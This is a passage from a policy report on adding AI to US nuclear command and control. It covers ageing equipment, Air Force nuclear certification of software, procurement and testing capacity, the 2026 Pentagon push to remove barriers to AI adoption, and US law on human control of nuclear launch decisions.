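The dispute still reached the nuclear weapons agencies. In the first week of March the National Nuclear Security Administration, which had been working with Anthropic to evaluate Claude, told its teams to pause any work it funded that used the company's AI, and sent Anthropic stop-work orders. The Pentagon gave its own components 180 days to remove the company's products from all systems and networks. Any Pentagon nuclear staff who had built a tool on Claude would have had that long to find a replacement, test it and get it approved.

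## Old equipment, nuclear certification and procurement

Six months is a short time to replace, test and approve software for nuclear forces. The Air Force took longer than that to replace the floppy disks in one command system. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, reported that the Strategic Automated Command and Control System, which carries messages to nuclear forces, still ran on IBM computers from the 1970s and used eight-inch floppy disks. The Air Force planned to modernise the storage by autumn 2017 but finished in June 2019. The new storage did the same job, and much of the hardware around it was still decades old.

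A learned system would be a much bigger change. It would need suitable computers, a supply of data, money, skilled staff and nuclear certification (formal approval for use with nuclear weapons). No single organisation controls all of these.

### What old equipment could run

Estimates of the number of separate programmes in American NC3 range from just over 200 to 250. Hays writes that many components use analogue technology and are only now becoming digital. Analogue equipment represents a signal as a continuously varying quantity, such as a voltage, which engineers must convert into numbers before a machine-learning system can use it. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists roundtable judged that much of the network was not modern enough to run AI in operations.

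Old computers are a greater obstacle for large AI models than for small ones. The collision-avoidance networks verified for unmanned aircraft have about 13,000 parameters each. At four bytes per parameter, one network takes up 52,000 bytes and would fit on a single eight-inch floppy disk, which held at most about 1.2 million bytes. A computer that did a million operations a second could run it in a few hundredths of a second. A small language model with seven billion parameters would fill about 5,800 of these disks, even at one byte per parameter, and the same computer would need about four hours to produce each word. A simple classifier could therefore run on very modest equipment, but a language model would need modern machines of its own.

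Slow communications links are harder to work around. The very-low-frequency radio link to submarines carries a few hundred bits a second. At 300 bits a second, an order of 300 characters takes about eight seconds to send, and a one-megabyte satellite image takes more than seven hours. A machine-learning system would have to run where the sensor data arrive and send only its conclusions over such a link. The recipients could not check those conclusions against the data.

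New equipment will remove some of these limits, but slowly. In March 2026 Admiral Correll of US Strategic Command told senators that the move to new bombers, submarines and missiles would last for the next 15 years, according to the hearing transcript, *To Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Space Command* (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026). Until then, the command network will have to serve both old and new forces. Hays also warns that digital equipment is vulnerable to cyberattack in ways the analogue systems were not. Participants in the roundtable saw one advantage in the slow pace, which is that designers can still decide which parts of the new network should be able to use AI.

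### How an item becomes certified

American nuclear certification rests on four standards, which the Department of Defense's *DOD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) restates. The services must prevent a weapon in an accident from producing a nuclear explosion. They must prevent anyone from deliberately arming or launching a weapon without a proper order, and prevent a weapon from being armed or launched by mistake. They must also prevent unauthorised access or actions "by physical or digital means". The standards had not changed in substance since 1960, according to the department's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, and the reference to digital means is new.

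All four standards serve the "never" half of the always/never requirement. They are not absolute, because the department defines "prevent" as minimising the possibility of an event and adds that the word does not imply absolute assurance. In principle, this allows a system with a known error rate, but the instruction sets no numerical limit on that rate.

The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Certification Program* (2024) shows how one service applies the standards. Suppose it wants to change the software that passes an arming signal through a bomber. The change goes through four phases:

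1. **Identification.** The programme manager describes the change in an impact statement. The Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center sends this to every office that might have to approve the change. If they all agree that it has no effect on certification, a letter ends the process. Otherwise the manager writes a plan that lists every test, document and approval needed, and the offices sign it.
2. **Execution.** The Center checks that the bomber still works properly with the weapon, and the Air Force Safety Center checks the safety of the design. A surety group reviews the restrictions on how crews may use the system, which an under secretary of defense must approve. Another office approves the technical manuals. The command that will use the bomber then trains the crews, checks their reliability and inspects the first unit. When all this is complete, the Center's commander signs a summary and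 the item goes on the Master Nuclear Certification List.
3. **Fielding.** The programme manager releases the software to the units with formal instructions for installing it.
4. **Sustainment.** Inspectors and engineers watch for defects. Any change that affects the certification sends the item back to the identification phase.

Not every change needs every step, and officials can formally accept the risk if a design doesn't meet a rule. But certification covers even the chains and straps that hold a weapon in place during transport, and units with a nuclear mission must review changes to the list at least once a month.

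The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020, amended 2022) sets separate rules for software. The strictest review applies to software that can start or alter a "critical signal", such as one that arms or launches a weapon. A team from a different company or government organisation than the developer's examines the source code for sabotage as well as mistakes. The team then rebuilds the program from that code and compares the result, bit for bit, with what the developer delivered. The developer cannot hire anyone from the review team to work on the same program for at least three years.

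Less critical software gets a similar independent review without the search for sabotage. If an update does not change the nuclear code and is unlikely to affect it, the developer may only have to repeat existing tests to show that the critical signals still work.

### A retrained model meets the rules

These rules suit a program that stays the same for years. Engineers could fix a learned system's weights, but they would want to retrain it when an enemy introduced a new missile or a sensor changed. The Air Force counts data files and external parameters as software if they affect what a weapon system does, so new weights would probably count as a new version even if the program that ran them had not changed.

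| Rule | Model with fixed weights | Model retrained every few months |
|---|---|---|
| Only certified versions may enter service | Can comply | Every version needs a new decision |
| Reviewers must be able to understand and audit the source code | They can read the program but not the meaning of the weights | The same difficulty returns with every version |
| Reviewers rebuild the software and compare it bit for bit | They would have to repeat the training exactly | They would have to do this every time |
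| The extent of retesting depends on which code changed | No retest while nothing changes | Training may change every weight, so no part is clearly unaffected |
| Software must not modify its own instructions | Can comply | Can comply if engineers retrain it outside the weapon system |

Fixing the weights would therefore solve the problem of frequent changes, but not the problem of auditing the weights. The bit-for-bit comparison would also be awkward, because large training runs divide the arithmetic among many processors, which may add numbers in a slightly different order each time. Rounding then produces small differences that can grow as training continues. Engineers can force the order to stay the same, but this usually slows training. Reviewers could instead compare two copies of the finished weights, but this, like a digital signature, would not show how the developer made them.

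Developers of critical nuclear software also cannot use a commercial or open-source product unless they can obtain and fully review its source code. A company that keeps its training data and code secret could hardly meet this requirement, so most leading language models would be ruled out before testing.

If certification takes 18 months and engineers retrain a model every three months, six newer versions will exist on the day the first enters service. If the engineers then submit the latest one, the first version will be three years old when it is replaced. This delay matters more for a classifier that has to recognise the latest missiles than for software that predicts when an antenna will wear out, because antennas wear in much the same way from year to year.

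The Air Force has tried to allow faster updates. The 2022 amendment added rules for continuous delivery, the practice of releasing software in small, frequent steps. In June 2025 the service began a wider rewrite of the manual. Segura's *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria* reports that more than 80 specialists worked on it for three days and that the service wanted to give acquisition programmes more flexibility. AFMC's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025) reports that the service expected to publish the new edition later that year, but none appears to be public yet.

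More flexible rules would help most with software that engineers can divide into parts. The existing manual recommends keeping the code for critical signals in a small, separate component, so that engineers can update everything else without touching it. A maintenance model could likewise run on its own computer, with no way to affect a critical signal. Engineers could not isolate the critical code this way if the model itself decided whether to pass such a signal, because the part that needed retraining would also need the strictest review.

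### Where certification stops

The Air Force software rules cover data used to target, arm, launch, release, authorise or monitor a nuclear weapon, or to make one safe. They exempt aircraft mission-planning software from safety design certification on the grounds that a person shows human intent by entering the targeting data into the weapon system. A planning tool built with machine learning could therefore suggest targets and routes without this certification, as long as a person entered them. The safeguard depends on that person's willingness to question the suggestions, which automation bias weakens.

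It is less clear whether the nuclear certification rules cover warning systems. The Department of Defense defines a nuclear weapon system as a weapon and the means of delivering it, with the associated equipment, procedures and people. A satellite that detects enemy launches does not obviously fit this definition. A separate, classified directive covers the safety and security of nuclear command and control. The public rules therefore show that certification is a serious barrier to learned software close to the weapon, where hardly anyone proposes to use it, but leave unclear how much it hinders software for warning and decision support, the uses people argue about most.

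The rules for navigation software hint at how the Air Force might treat a warning tool. If a weapon system has two independent ways of finding its position, such as radar and inertial sensors, the software for each may not need independent review. But the software that combines their results would most likely need the strictest review. By the same logic, a program that merged satellite and radar warnings would face the strictest review, because an error there could defeat both sources at once.

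### Who owns, buys, tests and approves

An official who wanted to add a machine-learning system to NC3 would have to deal with many organisations, several of which are responsible for both nuclear weapon systems and the command network.

| Organisation | Main part in the process |
|---|---|
| US Strategic Command | Leads the NC3 enterprise and depends on its systems |
| The military departments, such as the Air Force and Navy | Buy and maintain weapon systems, and certify equipment, software and people |
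| Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment | Oversees nuclear surety and approves safety rules |
| The Pentagon's Chief Information Officer | Sets cybersecurity and communications-security standards |
| National Security Agency | Certifies its own software for codes and keys, and looks for weaknesses in systems |
| Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | Reports independently on tests in realistic conditions |
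| Department of Energy | Qualifies its own software for nuclear weapons |

Hays notes that the Pentagon tried to centralise responsibility by making the head of Strategic Command the leader of the whole NC3 enterprise, with a centre to support him, but finds that too many responsibilities remain divided. Strategic Command can ask for a tool, but the service that owns the equipment usually has to fund it and get it certified. A service that expects little benefit may prefer to spend its budget on aircraft or ships.

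GAO found a related problem in the Pentagon's effort to connect its command networks, which includes NC3. According to Fujimoto and Benz, GAO recommended in 2025 that the department create a framework to guide investment and measure progress, find a way to share lessons, and identify and address the main obstacles. These are basic management tools, and the department had already been working on the network for years. GAO was examining the wider network, so its findings are only indirect evidence about NC3.

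Buying from new companies is difficult too. Participants in the 2025 roundtable who had worked in government said that many military technology start-ups had high valuations but little to sell. They saw little hope that such products would reach the market without a clear appropriation from Congress. Companies may be reluctant to develop a specialised nuclear tool without funding, and Congress may be reluctant to fund one that nobody has shown to work.

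### Testers and cleared staff

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ended contractor support for the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation and cut its staff by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. Five months earlier, the Department of Defense had confirmed the office's role in nuclear surety. The office observes and reports on tests of whether nuclear weapons and their command systems would survive in realistic conditions. It also conducts independent cybersecurity assessments and approves cybersecurity test plans.

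The services run most of the tests themselves, so the cut does not prove that any test of a nuclear system was cancelled. But it left fewer people to question the services' results. Learned systems would increase that work, because testers would have to examine the data, the model and the behaviour of the officers who use it, and repeat much of this after retraining.

Few people have both the skills and the permissions this work requires. General Cotton's request for data scientists at several levels of classification suggests that Strategic Command did not have enough of them. The Department of Defense's *DOD Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Assurance* (2017) also requires anyone assigned to certain nuclear duties to pass a reliability check first and remain under continuous evaluation. The criteria include emotional stability, sound judgement and a positive attitude towards nuclear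 weapons duty. A programmer training a general model would probably not need this approval, but an engineer working on the live command system might.

The independence rules make the shortage worse. For critical software, the Air Force needs one team to build a program and another, from a different organisation, to review it. If the program contained a learned system, both teams would need people who understood machine learning and were cleared to see secret material. The developer could not fill gaps in its team by hiring the reviewers. Better tools might eventually automate some of the review, but the Air Force would then have to decide how far to trust them.

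### No agreed test for a proposal

Even an official with money, staff and modern computers would have had no agreed way to show that a use of AI was acceptable. Participants in the roundtable knew of no American guidance or metrics for judging such proposals, and no method for comparing AI with other ways of reaching the same goal. For example, supporters often say that faster analysis would give the President more time to decide. A change in doctrine might also provide more time, perhaps by removing the need to launch before an incoming attack lands, and might be less risky than new software.

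In its policy memo, the Federation of American Scientists proposes a standard risk assessment to fill part of this gap. Evaluators would measure how often a model presents false information as fact, using data, possibly classified, like those it would process in service. They would observe operators using the model in realistic conditions, including when tired, distracted or under pressure. They would also red-team the model and its operators. Uses in which a failure could affect escalation would face stricter oversight than uses such as modelling how warheads age.

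Strategic Command, the National Nuclear Security Administration, DARPA and two Pentagon policy offices would write the guidance. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would then apply it with Strategic Command. DARPA and the digital office would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, through which the Defense and Energy departments coordinate the nuclear arsenal. The council lacks members who specialise in AI.

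The memo's plan would bring people who understand AI into decisions early, and its insistence on including tired and distracted operators is sensible. But the memo does not propose how many errors would be too many, which is the hardest part of any such standard. It also does not explain how the assessment would fit with nuclear certification. The military departments certify weapon systems, while the memo assigns the new assessment to other offices. A tool might pass one process and fail the other, or each set of officials might assume the other had checked a difficult point.

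The United States appears to have issued no public guidance of this kind since. The surety instruction of December 2024 treats emerging technologies mainly as threats to assess and does not mention AI. Congress has declared that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, and commanders have promised to keep a human in the loop, but an engineer cannot use these policy statements to decide whether a particular model is good enough. Classified guidance may exist, but the companies and researchers who might design suitable systems could not easily follow it.

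### How AI can arrive by another route

Nuclear certification covers equipment, software and people, but not all the information that decision-makers receive. AI can therefore influence nuclear decisions through that information without being part of a certified system.

Intelligence is the most direct route for AI into nuclear decision-making. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes Rhombus Power, which reportedly foresaw Russia's invasion of Ukraine and has a $200 million Air Force contract for an AI platform to support strategic decisions. One of its products made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, and 25,000 of them (78%) were accurate. Because these were everyday forecasts, their accuracy is little evidence of how useful the product would be in a nuclear crisis.

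The company also says its software helped calm a confrontation between India and Pakistan by identifying activity at Pakistani bases that others could have mistaken for nuclear preparations. But the same kind of software could wrongly report harmless activity as preparation for a launch. The New Republic is especially concerned about plans to disable enemy missiles before launch, since a false prediction could then prompt an attack on another state's nuclear forces. Neither use requires installing AI in the American nuclear command system.

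AI output can also reach nuclear decision-makers through conventional command networks. Suppose a learned system marks a group of vehicles on a satellite image as mobile missile launchers. A regional commander's staff adds them to a shared map, and an intelligence officer includes the map in a briefing. If the President later asks whether the enemy is preparing its nuclear forces, an adviser may cite the movement of the launchers. No certified equipment has changed, and perhaps nobody in the conference knows that software identified the vehicles.

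Equipment can also reach nuclear units before its certification is complete. Air Force rules allow the service to release an item for conventional missions first when it needs to. Crews are barred from using the item in nuclear operations until it is certified, but by then they may have come to rely on it. Roundtable participants likewise expected early uses of language models in training, simulation, wargaming and intelligence, which are close to NC3 but outside it. The Federation of American Scientists adds that AI may "blend by default" into core systems as ordinary computing comes to depend on it.

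Extending nuclear certification to every such tool would be impractical, because almost any military or intelligence system might one day supply a fact that matters in a nuclear crisis. A more modest remedy would be to record where each fact came from. Reports could carry a label showing which conclusions a machine-learning system had produced and whether an analyst had checked them against the original data. The label would have to be kept in every summary and briefing on the way to the President. No public rule requires such a label.

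## Who inside the institutions resists AI, who wants it, and why

Officials write the rules on certification and labelling and can change them, so how fast AI enters nuclear command depends partly on what officers, commanders and politicians want. An officer may reject an AI tool because they believe it could cause a false alarm, or that nobody would be accountable for its mistakes. They may also be protecting their career, or distrust new technology. Outsiders would see resistance in every case, but better software would overcome only some of it.

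### Caution that comes from the mission

Participants in the Federation of American Scientists roundtable who had worked in government said that people are unwilling to take risks with NC3, and inferred that most would expect AI to do more harm than good there. They knew the institutions well, but the published summary cites no survey of officers.

This caution follows from the always/never requirement. Shanahan writes that the standard for accuracy and reliability in nuclear operations is absolute. Current equipment doesn't meet that standard either, so in practice officers choose between its familiar faults and the unfamiliar faults of AI. Preferring the current equipment can be reasonable, because crews have learned to catch some of its faults.

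Contractors can be cautious too. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI 'Will Enhance' Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss* quotes Chris Adams, a manager at Northrop Grumman, who compared modernising NC3 to a child on playground rings taking hold of the next ring before letting go of the last.

Caution of this kind should vary with the stakes. Jon Wolfsthal, who directs the Federation's work on global risks, wrote in a paper for the roundtable that experts' general opinions on AI in NC3 tend to follow their "theological" views on nuclear weapons. The experts agree more often when they discuss particular uses. Someone who opposes automation in principle may have little objection to software that predicts when a part will fail. An officer who objects as strongly to maintenance software as to automated attack assessment probably distrusts the technology itself.

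### Someone has to answer for the decision

Nuclear operations have long depended on being able to trace decisions to a responsible official. If an officer passes on a false warning, investigators can ask what the officer saw and why it seemed convincing. Nobody can discipline a learned system, so a person has to answer for its mistakes, but the developer, tester, certifying official and operator could each blame one of the others.

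Wolfsthal gives an example of how small these decisions can be. A green box reading "missile fueling identified" conveys much less urgency than a flashing red one reading "missile launch preparation detected", though both could describe the same satellite image. When people design the display, someone chooses the words and colour and can defend the choice, but nobody chooses the wording if a language model writes a new label for each image.

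Wolfsthal also points out that the President's military and civilian advisers often need Congress to confirm their appointments or promotions, as part of the system of checks and balances. A model that offers the President options lacks the standing that confirmation gives, however good its advice.

Formal responsibility is not enough if the responsible person cannot judge the evidence. Herbert Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (*Texas National Security Review*, 2025) describes a hypothetical, fully automated chain that starts with sensor data and ends with a confident recommendation to the national leader. The leader makes the decision and would answer for it, but has only the information the system supplies.

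Greater accuracy would not remove this objection, but better records would help, and so would Shanahan's proposal that leaders require staff to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

### What a career rewards

Officers may also refuse a tool that would make the country safer because approving it puts their own careers at greater risk. Suppose the present equipment has a 2% chance each year of causing a serious false warning, and an AI tool would cut that to 1%. An officer with three years left in the post must decide whether to approve it. A serious false warning would do 10 units of damage to the officer's career if it came from a tool the officer had approved, but only 1 unit if it came from inherited equipment. The expected career damage is 3 × 1% × 10, or 0.3, if the officer approves the tool, which is five times the 3 × 2% × 1, or 0.06, if the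 officer refuses it.

Punishing delay can produce the opposite mistake. If refusing carries an extra penalty of 1, the officer's expected penalty for refusal rises to 1.06. The officer then does better by approving any tool with a failure rate below about 3.5% a year, including some that are more dangerous than the present equipment.

These numbers are invented. The roundtable's summary contains only a general remark that politics, bureaucracy and institutional norms limit the use of AI, which is weak evidence about careers. Interviewers could test the idea by asking what happened to officers who approved equipment that later failed, and to those who held up equipment that would have worked. Nuclear certification already spreads responsibility among many offices, which protects each person who signs but also gives more people a chance to refuse.

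### Distrust and lack of attention

Roundtable participants disagreed about whether leaders or the lower ranks were more reluctant to accept AI. Some suggested that national leaders, who are generally older, might be less likely to trust it. Others replied that leaders often accept it more readily than the lower ranks do. The two sides may have had different leaders in mind, since a president and a four-star general use technology very differently.

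Commanders' public statements support the second view, but commanders make them partly to win money for their programmes. Junior officers at warning centres seldom testify to the Senate, so the statements may not reflect their views. Some participants proposed studying how service members view AI. The West Point experiment measured how often cadets followed an AI's advice about pictures of aircraft, not whether they wanted AI in nuclear command.

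Usage figures suggest that simple distrust of AI is not widespread across the department. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reports that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI platform, had 80,000 daily users when it opened in December 2025 and 1.5 million in June 2026. That is about half of the department's three million personnel. However, many of them use it for routine office work, and the figure does not show what nuclear staff think.

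Published opinion is more negative. In February 2025 Lin used a chatbot to search for recent works on AI and nuclear weapons and found several hundred, most of them sceptical. He left out articles by members of the US military or about their opinions, so his results don't show what officers believe.

Some apparent resistance may come from being busy with other problems rather than from fear of the technology. Pranay Vaddi, a former arms-control official on the National Security Council staff, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that nuclear specialists asked why they needed to discuss AI when they had "a lot of other problems". They were already dealing with delayed weapons programmes and trying to decide how many more weapons the country needed. This is one person's recollection.

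### Commanders who want AI

General Cotton made the case for AI at a Pentagon intelligence conference in 2024. He described a nuclear command system that was decades old and faced growing threats, cyberattacks and more sensor data than people could handle. He said AI could inform leaders faster and give them more "decision space". He also wanted it to speed up data sharing with allies and help connect conventional and nuclear forces. Some roundtable participants worried that connecting these forces would let AI results from conventional systems spread into nuclear ones.

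As commander, Cotton wanted AI but insisted that it must never make the decisions. He also called for research into the cascading effects of AI models, unexpected behaviour, and the indirect ways AI could enter nuclear decisions. Shanahan, a retired general who urges caution, warned of much the same dangers in an article a year later. The two differ in emphasis. Cotton expected the benefits to outweigh the risks, while Shanahan wants detailed studies to begin at once and would accept outright bans on some uses if the studies supported them.

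Integrating AI has remained a goal under Cotton's successor, Admiral Correll. At the command's annual symposium in August 2026, he listed it as a modernisation task alongside new weapons and new command systems, Defense Daily's *STRATCOM* reported.

### The 2026 drive to remove barriers

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has pushed much harder to adopt AI quickly. The Department of War (2026) set out his policy in *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a memorandum of 9 January to senior leaders and the heads of the combatant commands, which include Strategic Command. Each command had 30 days to choose at least three AI projects to speed up and to appoint someone to lead the work. Hegseth told them to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

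The memorandum also requires anyone who denies a data request from the Pentagon's AI office to explain the refusal within seven days. The department will rank projects by speed and impact and wants the latest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release. Nuclear certification, which includes an independent code review and rebuilding the program, could hardly be completed in that time.

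A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The memorandum lists testing, evaluation and certification among the possible "blockers". In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks".

The memorandum's public text contains no exemption for nuclear systems. The four nuclear surety standards come from a department instruction, and the detailed software rules come from the Air Force. Neither document is a statute, so the memorandum, read literally, would let the board waive parts of them unless a law or a presidential order separately required those parts. But the memorandum does not single out nuclear rules for removal, and its classified annex might protect them. In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in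 the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp also judged that the Pentagon's main effort was outside nuclear systems. A sentence exempting the nuclear surety rules from waivers would remove the doubt and do little to slow the other projects.

The Department of the Air Force followed with its own *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), cleared for publication in April, which directs the service's data and AI board to move from "risk management" to "aggressive barrier removal". Testers are to gather enough evidence for a quick decision instead of completing "an exhaustive checklist", and leaders are to build a "fail fast, learn faster" culture. The strategy does not mention nuclear weapons, although the Air Force operates the bombers and land-based missiles and, according to Shanahan, owns more than 100 NC3 systems.

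Failing fast works when failures are frequent, do little harm and are easy to notice. A maintenance model that names the wrong part fails in this way, and engineers can correct it the same week. A warning system might run for years before an event exposed its fault, and the mistake could then be catastrophic. The Air Force says that assurance should match the risk of the mission, which would allow much stricter tests for nuclear systems, but it leaves the people responsible for each mission to work out what that means.

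The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, is addressed to the heads of the intelligence agencies and the Energy Department as well as the Pentagon. It replaced a Biden administration memorandum. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a decisive shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption.

### What law and policy forbid

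American commitments to human control are less firm than they sound. The pledge to keep a human in the loop, which Cotton repeated to the Senate in 2025, comes from the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. It is a policy, so an administration can change it without Congress. Lin also finds it unclear how the pledge applies beyond the decision to launch, to warning data and target recommendations.

Congress put a narrower statement into law in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. It says AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards" and names three things to protect: how the weapons work, the checks on messages from command authorities, and the principle that people must act to carry out the President's decisions. The wording covers what happens after the President decides but does not mention the information that leads to the decision. *U.S. Sets Historic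 AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, by Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, says the policy allows AI in early warning and strategic communications.

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026 contains nearly two dozen provisions on AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*, an overview of the act's notable nuclear provisions, lists none about AI. Some of the general AI provisions could still affect nuclear staffs. According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), the Pentagon must produce a standard way of assessing AI models by June 2027 and assess its major systems by January 2028. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. A tool for a small nuclear planning staff could have too few users to qualify, however serious its errors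 might be.

The 2026 act also requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days if it waives Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It concerns weapons, so it may not cover a program that summarises intelligence or merges warning data. Trump's June memorandum ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

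The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the act for fiscal year 2027 contains a clearer ban. It would forbid using AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The committee left out a ban on AI in nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon.

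| Measure | Status | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 Nuclear Posture Review | Policy | A human in the loop for actions critical to informing and executing the President's decisions | Which steps in warning and planning count as critical |
| Section 1638 of the 2025 act | Law, as a statement of policy | AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards | Warning, planning and advice, and how to measure a compromise |
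| 2026 act | Law | Assessment of major AI systems, and notice of waivers for autonomous weapons | Tools with few users, and software that is not part of a weapon |
| Senate committee's draft 2027 act | Not law | No AI in the decision to launch or detonate | Targeting, warning and advice |

According to Lin, nobody has seriously proposed what the draft would forbid, and its less prominent provisions might have more effect. Systems covered by its rules on autonomous weapons and military AI would need a way for humans to intervene and records of the data and logic used to choose targets. The Pentagon would have to keep a database of failures and near misses. Its operational testing office would have to confirm that the systems work in realistic conditions, although the administration proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

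The draft may not become law in this form. The House passed its version in July, but Senate Democrats blocked the Senate bill to protest the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. In mid-November the two chambers still had to negotiate and pass a final text, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

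### Caution as a safeguard

Shanahan believes that nuclear operations may be the best case for applying the precautionary principle, which holds that people should not take an action with possibly catastrophic effects until they understand its risks. He worries more about false confidence than about a machine that launches missiles. Several models, each with small errors, might build on one another's results to produce the picture that leaders see, and the combined error could be larger than anyone would expect from testing the models separately. He does not want to stop the adoption of AI, which he expects to be valuable in warhead design, weapon safety and scientific research.

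The political scientist Scott Sagan provided historical support for this kind of caution in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of accidents and near misses in American nuclear forces. Sagan compared two theories. According to the first, good design, training and backup systems can make a dangerous organisation extremely safe. According to the second, developed by the sociologist Charles Perrow, serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and leave little time to intervene. Sagan found that the nuclear record supported Perrow's theory more.

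One of Sagan's cases shows how a safety measure can create a new danger. In the 1960s the Air Force kept an armed bomber flying near the warning radar at Thule in Greenland, so that its crew could report whether a loss of contact with the base meant an attack. In January 1968 one of these bombers crashed a few miles from the base. If it had hit the radar, commanders might have lost contact with both at once, which could have looked like the start of a Soviet attack.

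A learned system added as an extra check could interact with the existing equipment in similarly unexpected ways. But Sagan also found that secrecy and the fear of blame made organisations slow to learn from their near misses, which is a reason not to rely on institutional caution. The alarm of November 1979 happened because an institution that took nuclear safety very seriously was running test software on live warning computers. Unwillingness to change equipment is a safeguard only if people also look for faults in the equipment they have. The Senate committee's proposed database of near misses would help them find those faults, provided officers could report mistakes without ruining their careers.

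### Caution as a cost

The opposing argument is that delay also does harm, because the old system keeps its faults while officials study the new one. Hegseth applies this argument to the whole department in his memorandum, and Cotton applies it to nuclear command when he describes an ageing network flooded with data. Lin doesn't argue for speed, but he thinks AI could sometimes strengthen human control over nuclear weapons, a possible benefit that blanket caution would give up.

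Lin's example is the continuous evaluation of people who work with nuclear weapons. Reports about their finances, drinking, conduct and health arrive all the time, and software could pick out the ones a person should read. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 people are a real concern, and the software flags 99% of them but also 1% of everybody else. It would flag about 110 people, only about 10 of whom would be real concerns. That rate of false alarms would be dangerous in a missile warning system, but here officials would have days to read the 110 files.

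Lin is more pessimistic about an AI system that combines all the warning data, arguing that it would almost certainly have mistaken the simulated attack of November 1979 for a real one. That is likely if the system had received only the data on the display, but one connected directly to the sensors might have detected, as the officers did, that the sensor data conflicted with the display.

Lin proposes six conditions for deciding between such cases, each of which makes a use of AI less risky. The table applies them to four uses, some of which Lin discusses. The ratings are this report's judgement, based on the evidence about data, testing and time.

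| Condition | Predictive maintenance | Evaluating personnel | Merging warning data | Recommending a response in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes have minor consequences | Mostly | Partly | No | No |
| Companies already do something similar | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| People have time to review the output | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Sometimes |
| People can find out the right answer | Yes | Partly | For single launches | No |
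| Work can continue if the AI fails | Yes | Yes | If officers keep the direct readings | If staff keep their skills |
| Something else can limit the worst result | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |

Lin says these conditions have no common scale and suggests that a use makes more sense the more of them it meets. Counting them could mislead, because a use might meet five and still be unacceptable if failing the sixth could start a war. The conditions are more useful for showing what designers would have to change. For instance, a system that merges warning data would rate better if it kept the direct sensor readings available, while a more accurate model might not change any of its ratings.

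Known weaknesses in existing systems are a strong argument for using AI in maintenance, personnel checks and detecting intruders on computer networks, but a weaker one for using it in attack warning. The faults that caused the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 had ordinary remedies, so those cases support modernising old equipment, which can be done without adding AI.

### More time without AI

The same question arises over decision time, the benefit that commanders mention most often. Suppose an intercontinental attack would land 30 minutes after launch. Officers need 6 minutes to detect and assess it, the conference takes 4 minutes to assemble and brief the President, and the order takes 5 minutes to reach the crews and for them to launch the missiles. That leaves the President 15 minutes to decide. AI that halved the time for detection and assessment would give the President 3 more minutes.

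A President who did not intend to launch before the attack landed could take hours or days to decide. The silo-based missiles might be destroyed in the meantime, but submarines at sea would probably survive. For this to work, the President or a successor would have to survive, along with the communications links. Some strategists would also object that giving up the option of a quick launch might weaken deterrence. Even so, this approach would give the President far more time than faster analysis could, and a false alarm would no longer force an immediate choice.

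Lin points out that a country could go further and eliminate its silo-based missiles, which would remove the reason to launch on warning. He takes no position on whether it should. The 2026 defence act permanently requires the United States to deploy at least 400 intercontinental missiles and keep 450 launch facilities, so eliminating them would take a new law. The United States could stop planning to launch the missiles on warning and still meet that requirement.

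AI might not give leaders extra time to decide. Some roundtable participants worried that faster analysis would encourage leaders to decide faster, and an adversary that expected this might speed up too. The Federation of American Scientists therefore recommends comparing each proposed use of AI with changes in doctrine, reorganisation and simpler equipment before adopting it. To show whether AI adds decision time, such a comparison would have to measure how quickly the software produces its answer and how long leaders deliberate in exercises with and without it.

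## The same obstacles in China, Russia and other nuclear-armed states

An adversary that wants to speed up its decisions with AI faces the same basic obstacles as the United States. No country has recordings of a large nuclear attack, and no country's engineers can specify which sensor readings would indicate one. States differ more in their politics, geography and fear of a surprise attack, so some may accept risks that others reject. The public evidence is fairly good on what Chinese specialists write, poor on Russia, and poorer still on most other nuclear-armed states.

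### What Chinese specialists write about data and trust

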